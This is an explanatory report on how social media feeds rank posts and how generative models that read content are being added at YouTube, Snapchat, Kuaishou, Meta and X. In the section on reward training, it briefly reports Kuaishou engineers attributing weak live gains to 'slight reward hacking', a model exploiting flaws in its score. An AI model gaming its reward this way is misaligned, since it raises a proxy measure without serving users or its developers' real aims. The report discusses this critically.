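# Social media recommenders built on generative models that understand content: effects, risks and governance

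## How feeds rank posts, and what changes when the model can read them

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. On social media, the items are posts and videos, and the chosen ones make up the feed, such as TikTok's For You page, YouTube's homepage, or the main screens of Facebook, Instagram and X. Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes how feeds changed over two decades. Early feeds showed posts from accounts a user had subscribed to. Then resharing let posts travel from friend to friend. Now software increasingly fills the feed with whatever it predicts the user will respond to, whoever posted it. TikTok relies mainly on these predictions, while most platforms still mix all three approaches.

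Platforms have predicted what a person will do next mostly from engagement signals, which are records of who watched, liked, replied to or shared what. A post's content has mattered much less. Platforms are now adding generative models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can process a post's words, pictures and sound. A content-reading recommender is one that uses a model's analysis of the post as well as users' reactions to it.

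### Retrieval, ranking and the score

No platform can carefully score billions of posts each time someone opens the app, so feeds select posts in two stages. Retrieval quickly and roughly narrows the posts to some hundreds of candidates, which a slower ranking stage then puts in order. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, already called this split "classic" when they described YouTube's system. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025), a lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos and the system then scores the top 200. A post that retrieval misses cannot be shown, however highly the ranking model would have scored it.

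Retrieval commonly relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that act like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Similar posts and similar users lie close together on this map. The software finds candidates by looking for posts near the user.

For each candidate, the ranking model then estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions: like it, share it, watch it to the end. The usual rule combines the estimates into one number:

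score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, after some adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the screen. X (2026) publishes this rule for its For You feed, with negative weights for actions such as blocking or reporting. A model trained on past behaviour predicts the probabilities. People at the company set the weights, which largely determine the system's objective, the quantity that the recommender is trained or tuned to increase.

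Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a share at 5 and a view to the end at 2. Either of two videos could take the top spot in one user's feed.

| | Weight | Repair guide | Filmed quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of watching to the end | 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Score** | | **1.35** | **1.71** |

The system ranks the quarrel above the guide, although the user is more likely to like the guide. It uses only records of what earlier viewers did, and has no information that one video shows how to mend a tap and the other shows two people shouting in a car park.

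The weights matter a good deal. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that, as Narayanan recounts from leaked documents, counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. Put 30 in place of 5 in the table and the quarrel leads by 2.96 to 1.60. Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. At 1.5 the quarrel still wins, but only by about 1.54 to 1.32. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan thinks it likely that posts which provoked comments then did better still, divisive ones included. Twitter's formula, published in 2023 before the company became X, also leaned on conversation: a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as half of one, according to a reading quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*

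### Why behaviour was enough

Software recommended videos for years with very little information about what was in them, and Narayanan's account of engagement prediction explains how. Most large recommenders predict a user's response to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts, and both kinds of similarity can be judged from behaviour. Users are similar if they engaged with the same posts, and posts are similar if the same users engaged with them. The data are also plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

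Data on behaviour can even replace information about content. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for the best predictions from them. The leading entries used matrix factorization, a method that looks for a small set of hidden qualities in films, and matching tastes in viewers, that would together reproduce the ratings. Given enough ratings, the method finds something like genres without any information about the films. It cannot name them, but it can predict ratings without doing so. *Recommending new movies* (Pilászy and Tikk, 2009) used the same data to compare ratings with metadata, the catalogue information about a film. It found that ten ratings of a new film were more useful for prediction than all of its metadata.

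That comparison tested behaviour against catalogue entries rather than the films themselves, which no software of the time could usefully process. In *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with modern text and image models. Recommenders that represent each item by an arbitrary ID number and learn everything else from behaviour had dominated the field for over a decade, while content-based models were used mainly for new items. The researchers replaced the ID with a model that processed a news headline, a clothing photo or a video's cover image, and kept the rest of the recommender the same. The content-based versions roughly matched the ID-based ones, even on items with plenty of history. But they could take more than 100 times the computing and training time, a serious objection for a company with billions of posts.

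Narayanan notes that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Predictions of how any one person will respond to any one post are weak, but they work much better in aggregate.

### Where behaviour runs out

When a post is a minute old, the recommender has no viewer behavior to learn from. Engineers call this cold start, a term that also covers new users, who have no history. *MESH* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's recommendations, treats a newly published item as cold until it passes set engagement thresholds. A new post can get stuck at this stage because it needs signals to reach the audience that would produce them.

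Models that learn only from behaviour have much more trouble with new posts than with new users. *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on public data, including MicroLens, a set of viewing records from a short-video platform. The researchers hid the last video each person had engaged with and checked whether it appeared among a model's top ten suggestions. For SASRec, a standard behaviour-only model, it did in 8.4% of cases when the video had appeared in the training data, but in only 0.07% when the video was new to the model. For new users the figure was 5.1%, though the model still had between one and ten of their past interactions to work with.

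This case is common on social platforms. According to the brokerage Webull's report on Meta's July 2026 earnings call, more than half of the recommended content in Instagram's feed is now less than a day old, and a large language model processes every public post there.

Behavioural data has another gap that collecting more of it does not close, because people can take the same action for quite different reasons. One person watches the quarrel to the end because it is funny, another because it is upsetting and hard to look away from, and the log records two completed views. *On YouTube's recommendation system* describes how the company ran into this problem repeatedly. Clicks were a poor guide because people clicked on videos that did not deliver what the title promised, so YouTube added watch time in 2012. It then found that "not all watchtime is equal", since people also stayed up late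 watching videos they later regretted. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict how everyone it had not asked would respond.

Narayanan attributes the problem to implicit feedback, the signals people give without deciding to. Someone may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor doesn't match their idea of one, then linger on an angry clip they will regret watching. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), he welcomed the fact that Twitter's formula apparently left out one such signal, the prediction that a user would dwell on a post. He argued that rewarding dwell amplifies posts people gawk at but would never choose to share. X's ranking model now predicts dwell, among other actions.

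Reading the posts would only partly help with this. A model that analyses video can distinguish a quarrel from a repair guide, but it can't determine from the video alone whether a given viewer was glad to have watched it.

Recommenders have long used information about a post's content, such as its language, title or description. Narayanan observes that this information matters most when a post is new and matters less as behavioural data accumulates. In 2011, YouTube built software to detect racy or violent videos and kept them out of recommendations. Many platforms estimate how likely a post is to be hate speech and demote it accordingly. The change is therefore one of degree, though it may be large. Instead of a handful of labels that each need their own classifier, platforms can use a general model that can pick up topic, tone and much else at once. According to *GRAB* (2026), a paper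 on click prediction, representations from language models help most with new and rarely seen items. They add little for items with long histories, where behavioural data already provides most of the information.

### Three things called "generative"

Companies and researchers now describe many systems as "generative" or "LLM-based" (built on large language models), but not all of them read posts. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "generative" to any recommender that uses a generative model at any stage, even if only to produce extra training data. That definition is too broad to show what a feed can detect in a post, which requires distinguishing at least three designs.

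**A language-model architecture trained on behaviour.** A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Some recommenders use the same architecture to predict a user's next action from their past views and likes, without reading the posts. X calls its ranking model "Grok-based", after xAI's chatbot model, but says the ranker learns relevance from engagement histories. Specialists disagree about whether such models count as generative. *GRAB* cites SASRec, the model that did so badly on new videos, as an example of generative modelling, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues class it as a traditional method.

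**Some models recommend a post by writing out a short code for it.** The code is often a semantic ID derived from the post's content. This gives the model some information about content, but it still learns which codes to write from what users did, so the method is a weak remedy for cold start. In the MicroLens test, the best code-writing system found 8.4% of familiar videos and 0.8% of new ones. A model that wrote titles instead of codes found 1.2% of new videos, but only 4.7% of familiar ones.

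**A model can analyse the content.** A language model, or a multimodal model that handles text, images, audio or video together, processes the post and produces a label, description or embedding for the recommender to use. This is the design that makes a recommender fully content-reading.

One platform can run all of these at once. X's published code, for example, has one service for understanding content and a separate ranker trained on user behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell from an announcement that a feed "runs on a large language model" whether any part of the feed reads the posts.

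### An input and an objective

Having a model read the posts changes the information that goes into the prediction, but what the feed should maximise is a separate decision.

*IDProxy* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multimodal model at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that turns the text and images of each new post into an embedding. This replaces the embedding normally learned from users' behaviour, which is not yet available for a new post. The ranking model still predicts clicks, and uses the new embedding only to predict them better. Prediction improved by 0.23% to 0.32% for posts less than a day old, about twice the gain across all posts, and time spent rose by 0.22% in a live test.

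In the invented example, suppose the quarrel is brand new. A behaviour-only system uses averages for new videos, say 0.05 for a like, 0.01 for a share and 0.40 for watching to the end. That gives a score of 0.90, so the repair guide ranks higher. Now add a model that recognises the footage as a quarrel, and suppose that quarrels do well with this user. The estimates rise to those in the table and the score rises to 1.71. The quarrel goes to the top within minutes of being posted, so the user sees it sooner than under the behaviour-only system.

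Changing the objective can reverse the ranking. A fourth term could be the probability that the user would give the video four or five stars in a survey, with a weight of 3. If that probability is 0.50 for the guide and 0.20 for the quarrel, the guide scores 2.85 and the quarrel 2.31. YouTube changed its objective when it introduced watch time. Views fell by 20% at once, but the company kept the change.

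A platform cannot demote violent videos unless something identifies them, so better knowledge of content widens the range of objectives a company could adopt, though it may not adopt them. Narayanan reports that in early 2021 Facebook used survey answers to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

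## Engineering papers: how recommenders that read content are built

Since early 2025, engineers at YouTube, Snapchat and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with about 400 million daily users, have published fairly detailed accounts of recommenders that process the content of videos. Their designs are quite similar. A multimodal model turns each video into a description or an embedding, and an algorithm compresses the embedding into a short code. A language model then learns to generate the codes of videos a user may watch next. In some systems, a further round of training pushes the model towards choices that earn a high score. The objective mostly enters at the end of this process, after the content has been encoded.

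### From video to embedding

The simplest way to use a multimodal model is to have it describe each video and leave the rest of the recommender unchanged. De Nadai, Damianou and Lalmas (2025), in *Describe What You See with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried this at Spotify. Qwen-VL, a freely available multimodal model, described the pictures in each clip, a related model described the sound, and a speech recogniser transcribed the words. A text encoder then turned the descriptions and transcripts into embeddings for two standard recommenders. The first, a "two-tower" model, averages the embeddings of the videos a person has watched and looks for videos with embeddings close to that average. The second was SASRec, the behaviour-only model from the cold-start tests, which here received content embeddings instead of ID numbers.

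The researchers used MicroLens-100K, a public sample of 719,405 interactions between 100,000 people and 19,738 short videos. For each of the last seven days of the data, they trained the model on earlier interactions and measured how often its top ten included the next video a person engaged with.

| What represents the video | Two-tower | SASRec |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader's title | 4.14% | 4.60% |
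| Sound, conventional encoder | 2.53% | 3.38% |
| Frames, conventional encoder | 3.93% | 4.56% |
| Title and frames together | 4.28% | 4.62% |
| Generated description of the sound | 4.05% | 4.54% |
| Generated description of the pictures | 4.89% | 4.82% |

Descriptions of the pictures beat the best conventional input by 14% in the two-tower model and by 4% in SASRec. Part of that advantage may come from the descriptions covering more of each clip. The conventional encoder processed 16 frames from the first 30 seconds, although clips ran to four minutes, and the descriptions helped more with clips longer than 30 seconds.

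De Nadai and colleagues argue that the descriptions convey tone, parody and cultural references, and therefore part of why a viewer might care. Their results support this only weakly. Accuracy barely changed when they swapped in a larger model that wrote richer descriptions (4.80% against 4.82%). They also didn't test a version with ID numbers alone, so the comparison ranks ways of representing content but can't show whether any of them works better than using behaviour alone.

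The companies give their models more information about each video. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a multimodal model that takes in the caption, the tags, a speech transcript, any on-screen text, the cover image and five frames. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (Collins, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SnapLGR, a system in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a description of each video and a second model combines the description and the video into one embedding.

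### Cutting the embedding into a code

A language model picks each word from a fixed list. Billions of videos are too many for such a list, and the collection changes by the minute. Semantic IDs avoid this problem by identifying each video with a few symbols from a small alphabet. As in a postcode, the first symbol gives the broad area and later symbols narrow it down.

The usual way to produce the code is residual quantisation. Each level has a codebook, a numbered list of reference points that the algorithm has learned from the data. The algorithm finds the reference point nearest to the embedding, writes down its number, subtracts it, and passes whatever remains (the residual) to the next level:

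code at level *l* = the number *k* of the entry that minimises ‖residual − entry *k*‖

next residual = residual − chosen entry

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to work through an example by hand. Suppose the repair guide from the earlier example has the embedding (7, 5), and each level has three entries.

| Level | Left to encode | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
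|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 5) | (1, 8), distance 6.7 | **(6, 3), distance 2.2** | (9, 9), distance 4.5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (−2, 0), distance 3.6 | (0, −2), distance 4.1 | **(1, 1), distance 1.0** |

At level 1 the nearest entry is number 2, (6, 3). Subtracting it from the guide's embedding, (7, 5), leaves (1, 2). The nearest entry to that at level 2 is number 3, so the guide's semantic ID is 2-3. Adding the two entries gives (7, 4), which is 1.0 away from the true embedding, compared with 2.2 after level 1 alone.

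A second video at (6, 1) would get the code 2-2, which has the same first symbol as the guide's code because the two videos lie in the same region. A third at (7, 4.5) would get 2-3, the same code as the guide, so the two could not be told apart by code alone.

Kuaishou uses three levels of 8,192 entries, enough for about 550 billion codes. Snapchat's levels have 1,024, 512 and 256 entries, enough for about 134 million. Collisions like the one above are common at Snapchat, where only 32% of videos have a code to themselves. A Snapchat code is better thought of as a small cluster of videos, and a separate step has to choose which of them to put forward.

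### Behaviour inside the code

Codes built purely from content turn out to be second best. Two videos can look alike and attract different people, or look different and attract the same ones. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, which describes YouTube's system, therefore trained the quantiser to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. Snapchat adopted the idea. Its engineers find pairs by a short random walk: start at a video, step to someone who engaged with it, then step to another video that the same person engaged with. Pairs that such walks connect often become training examples, with this penalty for video *i* and its partner:

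penalty = −log [ e^(similarity of *i* to its partner / τ) ÷ Σ e^(similarity of *i* to each candidate / τ) ]

The sum runs over the partner and the other videos in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates them. The penalty shrinks as the partner stands out from the rest. With this term, the share of Snapchat videos that have their own code rose from 17% to 32%.

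So a "semantic" ID partly reflects audience behaviour. New posts still benefit, because YouTube and Snapchat use co-viewing only to train the quantiser, and can then compute a code for a minute-old video from its content. But these systems still depend on past behaviour, because the quantiser learned from it which features of content matter and which to ignore.

### Teaching a language model the codes

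A code like 2-3 is a meaningless new word to a language model that has learned from ordinary text. To teach a Gemini model these codes, He and colleagues continue its training on a mixture in which half the examples are watch histories and half pair a video's code with its title, description, topics or speech captions. This stage covers about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. Snapchat uses a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and at this stage trains only the embeddings of the new codes, by having the model generate a video's description from its code. Both companies then fine-tune their models on what people watched.

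Collins and colleagues found that the codes lost most of what they had gained from language in that last stage. They measured whether codes with similar embeddings belonged to videos with similar descriptions, using a correlation in which 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.016 before any training and 0.322 after the description exercise. After fine-tuning on viewing histories, it fell to 0.167, almost the same as in a model that had skipped the description exercise (0.162).

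Kuaishou began with OneRec, which learned from codes and user data alone. Its engineers listed the lack of a link to language models as a limitation. They have since tried to get recommenders to reason in words before choosing what to recommend, as chatbots do with mathematics problems. Two early attempts gave no significant advantage over choosing directly, according to *OneReason Technical Report* (2026). The engineers attributed this to badly structured reasoning and to codes that the model could not connect to any meaning.

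Their new model, OneReason, first learns to translate between codes and descriptions. It is then trained to group a user's history into interests and follow how each one develops. Reasoning still did worse than direct answers when the engineers did the final training on videos, live streams, advertisements and shopping together. It did better on Kuaishou's benchmarks only after they trained each area separately and merged the results.

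### Writing the next code

Generative retrieval finds posts by having a model write their codes, much as a language model completes a sentence. The model receives a user's recent videos as a string of codes, along with details such as how much of each one the user watched. It assigns a probability to each possible first symbol of the next code, then to each second symbol given the first, and so on. If it gives 2 a probability of 0.6 as the first symbol and 3 a probability of 0.5 as the next, the repair guide's code has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The software keeps the most probable partial codes at each step and finishes with a list of candidates. Some finished codes don't belong to any video, though He and colleagues put the share at under 5%.

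An objective is already present at this stage. The *PLUM* training formula multiplies each example by a reward that engineers designed by hand, so some clicks count for more than others:

loss = −reward(user, clicked video) × Σ log P(next symbol | user, history, earlier symbols)

In practice YouTube uses the reward to decide which clicks go into the training data at all.

YouTube and Snapchat use the model only for retrieval and leave the final order to their existing ranking stages. Snapchat generates and stores each user's candidates in a daily batch job instead of running the model when someone opens the app. OneRec merges retrieval and ranking into one model, which makes the last step of the pipeline much more important.

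### The reward step

People can only watch what a recommender shows them, so a model trained to continue their viewing histories mostly learns to imitate the previous recommender. Kuaishou addresses this with reinforcement learning. The model proposes videos, each one gets a score, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely.

Chatbot companies can ask people which of two answers they prefer, but a recommender has only sparse records of what each person did. So in *OneRec* (2025), the first paper on the system, a separate reward model scored candidates, and the engineers used the scores to choose the preference data. The later technical report replaces this with a "P-Score", a single number produced by a neural network that learns to predict clicks, long views, likes and other actions and combines them. The P-Score serves the same purpose as the weighted sum in an ordinary ranking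 formula, but the balance between actions can vary by user. Engineers still set how heavily each action counts in training.

For a random 1% of users in the training data, the model generates 512 candidates, and each gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If four candidate videos score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the last has an advantage of about +1.4 and the first about −1.4. Training makes the model more likely to write the code of the 0.4 video and less likely to write that of the 0.2 video. The formula uses only the scores, so the reason a video scored well makes no difference to its advantage.

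The choice of score matters a great deal. When the engineers rewarded the model only for the predicted chance of a view, watch time was 5.2% higher than under the old system, but people watched 15% fewer videos. Without reward training, watch time was 4.6% higher and people watched 13% fewer videos. In another comparison, a change to the training method raised the predicted score by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed this to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the score.

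OneRec's developers found that, without filtering, it showed many more videos from viral content farms, which are accounts that mass-produce recycled clips. To reduce this, they multiplied the scores of such videos by a factor below one whenever their share passed a limit. Exposure to these videos fell by 9.6% with no loss of watch time.

The live test shows more clearly how much the score matters. With reward training alone, OneRec roughly matched the old system on time in the main app, which rose by 0.01%, but likes fell by 2.0% and follows by 2.9%. When the engineers also used the reward model to choose among the videos OneRec proposed, time in the app rose by 0.54%, likes by 2.4% and follows by 3.2%. Both versions used the same content codes.

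*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) keeps the method but adds rewards based on users' actual behavior, partly because a model can raise a predicted score without making better recommendations. It also adjusts watch time for video length, so that long videos don't get higher rewards just for being long.

### How much does reading the content add?

None of the main company papers reports the obvious experiment, in which the same system runs with content removed. Several come near it.

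He and colleagues removed features from YouTube's codes one at a time and measured how often the right video appeared among the top ten. It did so 14.4% of the time with the full version, 12.8% with one content embedding instead of several, and 12.6% without the co-viewing data. Using several embeddings and using co-viewing data therefore helped about equally in this test. But the team left watch history out of the model's input, which probably makes the codes look more important than they are in the live product.

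At Snapchat, the new model found more than twice as many of the right codes as the earlier generative system (11.1% against 4.6%). Collins and colleagues found that very little of this improvement came from content or language.

- Both models used the same content-based codes in this comparison, so the codes can't explain the gap.
- Changing the architecture to the kind that chatbots use, at equal size and with no language training, improved results by 30% to 50%. A chatbot-style model with 13 million parameters matched an older design with 220 million.
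- Starting from a model that had already learned language, and then teaching it the descriptions, raised the share of users for whom it found at least one right code from 34.1% to 34.7%.
- Replacing Snapchat's older codes with the new ones raised the share of right videos found from 2.72% to 2.77%.

YouTube's results for language training are a little more favourable. Starting from a trained language model raised the hit rate from 0.19 to 0.23 without the stage that mixes watch histories and descriptions, but only from 0.27 to 0.28 with it. The stage itself clearly helps, but half of its data is watch histories, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from text.

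Kuaishou compared semantic IDs with arbitrary ID numbers for representing a user's past videos. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the predicted rate of long views was 0.4467 with semantic IDs and 0.4447 with ID numbers, and the predicted rate of likes was identical. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that content works about as well as ID numbers for familiar items. The engineers prefer semantic IDs mainly because the company then doesn't have to store and update a separate entry for each of billions of videos.

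The benefit for videos with little history is harder to isolate. YouTube's new retrieval model spread its recommendations over more videos than the old one. It took 2.6 times as many different long videos to account for 95% of impressions (each showing of a video to a user), and 13 times as many Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. A model that applies what it learns about one video to similar ones can recommend obscure videos with some confidence. But the two systems were compared as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from content.

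### A model that picks the next subject

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and YouTube gave content a more independent role in *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*. They wanted to recommend videos that were relevant but unexpected. They sorted videos into a four-level tree of topics, each with a written description, and counted the next video as serendipitous if it shared a broader topic with the current one but belonged to a different narrow topic. For example, a video on restoring chairs might count as serendipitous after one on mending taps.

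The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 on the serendipitous pairs from the platform's logs that had satisfied users most. The model takes four frames of a video and generates a description of what is happening, reasoning about it and a topic to try next. A conventional recommender then picks a video within that topic for each user. This avoids running the compute-intensive model for billions of individual choices.

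In offline tests, models that processed video frames picked the right topic more often than one that had only text. Adding text to the frames without asking the model to reason made results worse. The team ran the model only on the most popular videos, which account for 80% of impressions, so this design does little for cold start.

In a live test of more than 30 days, the new model made a larger share of unique recommendations, meaning ones no other model on the platform had made, than any model it was compared with. Users also responded better to its recommendations than to those of an existing model built for exploration. The advantage was greater when a separate classifier judged the starting video visually interesting. This is consistent with the frames mattering, although such videos may also differ in other ways. The results can't be credited to content alone, because the team also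 changed the objective by choosing training examples for novelty and satisfaction.

### What the live tests measured

All these companies ran A/B tests, live experiments in which randomly chosen users get a changed version of the product.

| Source | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, long videos | Best existing retrieval model, with an equally enlarged quota | Views +0.80%, satisfaction +0.06% |
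| He and colleagues, Shorts | The same | Views +0.39%, satisfaction +0.39% |
| Collins and colleagues | Earlier generative system | View time +0.37%, time spent +0.09% |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, main app | Existing multi-stage system | Watch time +1.98%, time in app +0.54% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, main app | First version of OneRec | Time in app +0.47% |

These are small changes to very large numbers. Kuaishou treats 0.1% more time in the app as significant. Snapchat's gain in time spent is barely distinguishable from zero, because the margin of error is as large as the gain. As Collins and colleagues point out, Snapchat's test also changed the codes, the model and the serving software at once, so it measures only their combined effect.

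Nearly every outcome these papers report is a form of engagement. YouTube's satisfaction metric is the main exception, and on long videos it barely moved while views rose. Wang and colleagues treat a rise in the number of people who spent more than ten minutes a day on the platform as evidence of satisfaction, and Collins and colleagues describe longer sessions as "high-intent engagement". But both figures would also rise if people stayed up too late using the platform.

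The headline results don't cover regret, sleep, mood, or whether people would endorse their feed on reflection. The Snapchat test and the first OneRec test each lasted a week, too short to detect a slow effect on any of these. *OneRec Technical Report* acknowledges that its reward design is "very rudimentary" and that a good recommendation is hard to define. The papers provide very little evidence about anything except whether the systems predict and hold attention.

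### Making the video as well as choosing it

When a model writes the code of a video that a user would like, that code may describe a video that nobody has made. The systems above discard such a code or look for a close match. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the code as instructions for making a new video. Kuaishou has deployed this system in advertising.

Each video gets two separate codes, one for its content (people, objects, topics) and one for its style (pace, atmosphere, visual treatment). The recommender predicts both codes for a user. A language model turns the predicted codes into a shot-by-shot script and adds details of the product on sale. Three agents then plan the pictures, the sound, and the subtitles and effects. The agents are one language model with three sets of instructions, and they use video and audio generators to produce the material.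 The system may review and revise the result twice.

The training objective puts users' responses first:

reward = user feedback − λ₁ × max(0, required match − match) − λ₂ × max(0, required quality − quality)

User feedback combines recorded actions, such as clicks and purchases, with predictions of them. "Match" is how well the video fits the predicted interests, and the λs set the size of the penalties. A video loses points if it falls below the threshold for match or quality, but gains none for exceeding it. Once a video meets both thresholds, its reward rises only with more clicks, likes or purchases.

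A video takes about three minutes to make, which is too long for a user to wait, so the system makes videos ahead of time and files them by code. When a user's predicted code matches one on file, the system shows that video. Otherwise it shows the nearest available match and adds the missing video to a queue. Anyone with the same code can get the same video, so each video is tailored to a group rather than to one person. The paper's example is a video for a woman aged 25 to 34 with an interest in baby care and good-value shopping.

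In live tests the full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over Kuaishou's existing generative recommender. Cheng and colleagues report that the new codes alone, with no generated video, raised it by 0.90%, so the videos added about one percentage point, although the paper attributes the 1.87% gain to them. Twenty people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, also judged the videos' quality. They preferred the agents' videos in 53% of comparisons and those from a fixed production pipeline in 34%. The comparison did not include videos made by people.

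*TailorMind* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an academic project, generates ordinary posts and videos from users' histories on three Chinese platforms, Rednote, Bilibili and Hupu. The system writes a profile of the user in plain language, then tests it by having a language model rank 100 items using only the profile. The user engaged with one of those items, and if it ranks too low, the model rewrites the profile and tries again. The system then uses the finished profile to guide a new post, with posts that suit the user's tastes as examples of style.

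Zhou and colleagues tested this offline, using automated scores for qualities such as novelty and visual appeal. They also used web searches to check the generated posts for invented facts, which a recommender can't introduce when it only chooses among posts that people have made.

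## Company statements and published code: what is running now

The engineering papers show that YouTube, Snapchat and Kuaishou have used content-based codes in live feeds. But a paper describes a system at one moment, often during a short test, and the company may have changed it since. Companies' statements to investors and, in X's case, published code are better evidence of what is running now. Even so, executives tend to mix launches with plans, and published code can contain features that nobody has switched on.

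### Meta: a language model on every public Instagram post

The most specific claims about Instagram, which has two billion daily users, come from Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that a large language model now processes every public Feed post and Reel (a short video) on Instagram, and analyses them "across dimensions from topics to tone". Meta reached that point earlier in the year and is working to cover more of Facebook. In the second quarter it also began using its own Muse models to summarise videos and sort them by topic.

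Li was vaguer about what happens to the results, saying that Meta "can" pass them to the systems that handle ranking, recommendations and policy enforcement. We don't know how much a post's tone, for example, affects its position in anyone's feed, or whether the main ranking model uses tone at all. Li said that language models make the existing systems smarter by working out what posts are about and by generating better training data. Meta also uses agents built on language models to evaluate content quality, spot trends and test changes to the ranking.

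Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that language models add an understanding of what a post is about, why it is compelling, what people are interested in and "what their goals are" when they open the app. He said this lets Meta show more relevant and engaging content that better reflects those goals.

Viewing records alone make it hard to tell someone who is learning plumbing from someone who finds burst pipes funny, and a model that can distinguish a tutorial from a blooper has a better chance. But content can be engaging without serving anyone's goals, and the gains Li reported were mostly in engagement. Time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage over the year, and time spent on Facebook video grew by 9%. Li told investors that revenue depends on delivering engaging experiences and on making money from that engagement, which suggests that the company will use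 the new information to increase engagement and revenue.

Meta does not yet use a language model to choose posts. Li listed "LLM-native" recommenders among the company's longer-term projects. The milestone for the first half of 2026 was a research finding that a large model that engineers kept training on recommendation data improved predictably as they scaled it up.

Generative models are further along in advertising. Meta Generative Recommender uses language models to predict the best ad from ad content and a person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Meta has put a first generative model into ad retrieval. In early pilots, using language models to analyse users' preferences increased the actions that advertisers want people to take in their apps by 1%.

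Zuckerberg also expects Meta's image and video generators to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the feed, as a third source after posts from friends and creators. In July this was still a forecast, whereas the analysis of public posts was already running.

### The 15-basis-point gain

Meta shipped what Li described on the call as its largest single ranking improvement on Reels to date. It raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. At that rate, someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would open it five or six more times a year.

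In the call, this figure came shortly after the passage about language models, but Li attributed it to faster inference (the model computes its predictions more quickly) and a new architecture that draws on more of each user's history. Both help a model predict from behaviour, and neither requires it to process text or images. The result is therefore not evidence for content reading. If anything, it suggests that Meta could still gain from behavioural data in 2026, despite already having so much of it.

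The gain was largest in reshares and time spent, which Li called strong indicators of better matching between content and users. They may be, but Facebook ran into trouble when it weighted reshares heavily, so more resharing is at best ambiguous evidence that people are seeing what suits them.

Content reading is more likely to have contributed to the rise in fresher posts. More than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed are now less than a day old, a share that more than doubled in a year. Li credited faster infrastructure and better modelling of new videos, without separating their effects, and said they allow Meta's largest ranking models to identify high-quality Reels "at creation". At that moment nobody has watched the video, so the model must rely on its content, its creator's record or both. Faster infrastructure could also explain much of the change, because a system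 that updates within minutes can learn from a post's first few dozen viewers.

### X: a ranker that identifies posts by number

In October 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised that Grok would read every post and watch every video to decide what to recommend. According to Social Media Today, Musk later said that AI alone had driven the feed since November 2025. X's published code shows a more complicated system than Musk described.

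X first released the code on 20 January 2026 and pledged to publish again every four weeks, PPC Land reported. The next major release came nearly four months later, on 15 May. A third, on 13 August, made the public codebase roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

*Phoenix* (2026), X's documentation for the model that retrieves and ranks posts, lists what the ranker receives:

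- the user's ID
- the user's history: which posts, by which authors, what the user did with each, and in which part of the app
- the candidate posts, each with its author and the part of the app where it would appear

The May code adds the post's age, in one-hour steps up to 80 hours. The list does not include the post's words, pictures or sound.

In the system that X describes as "Grok-based", the ranker identifies each post by an ID number. Two hash functions, which are formulas that scramble a number in a repeatable way, convert the ID into two row numbers in a large table of embeddings. The model looks up those rows, does the same for the author, and combines the results. The rows get their meaning from training on what users did, so the system still has the cold-start problem. The rows for a post that went up a minute ago are nearly useless, because any training they have had came from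 other posts that happened to be assigned the same rows. The model has to rely on the author and the post's age instead.

That description is accurate only in the sense that X's engineers adapted the architecture of Grok-1, an earlier language model from xAI, to process histories of likes and replies instead of text. X also says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. In its comment *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI called Grok's role in prioritising posts unclear.

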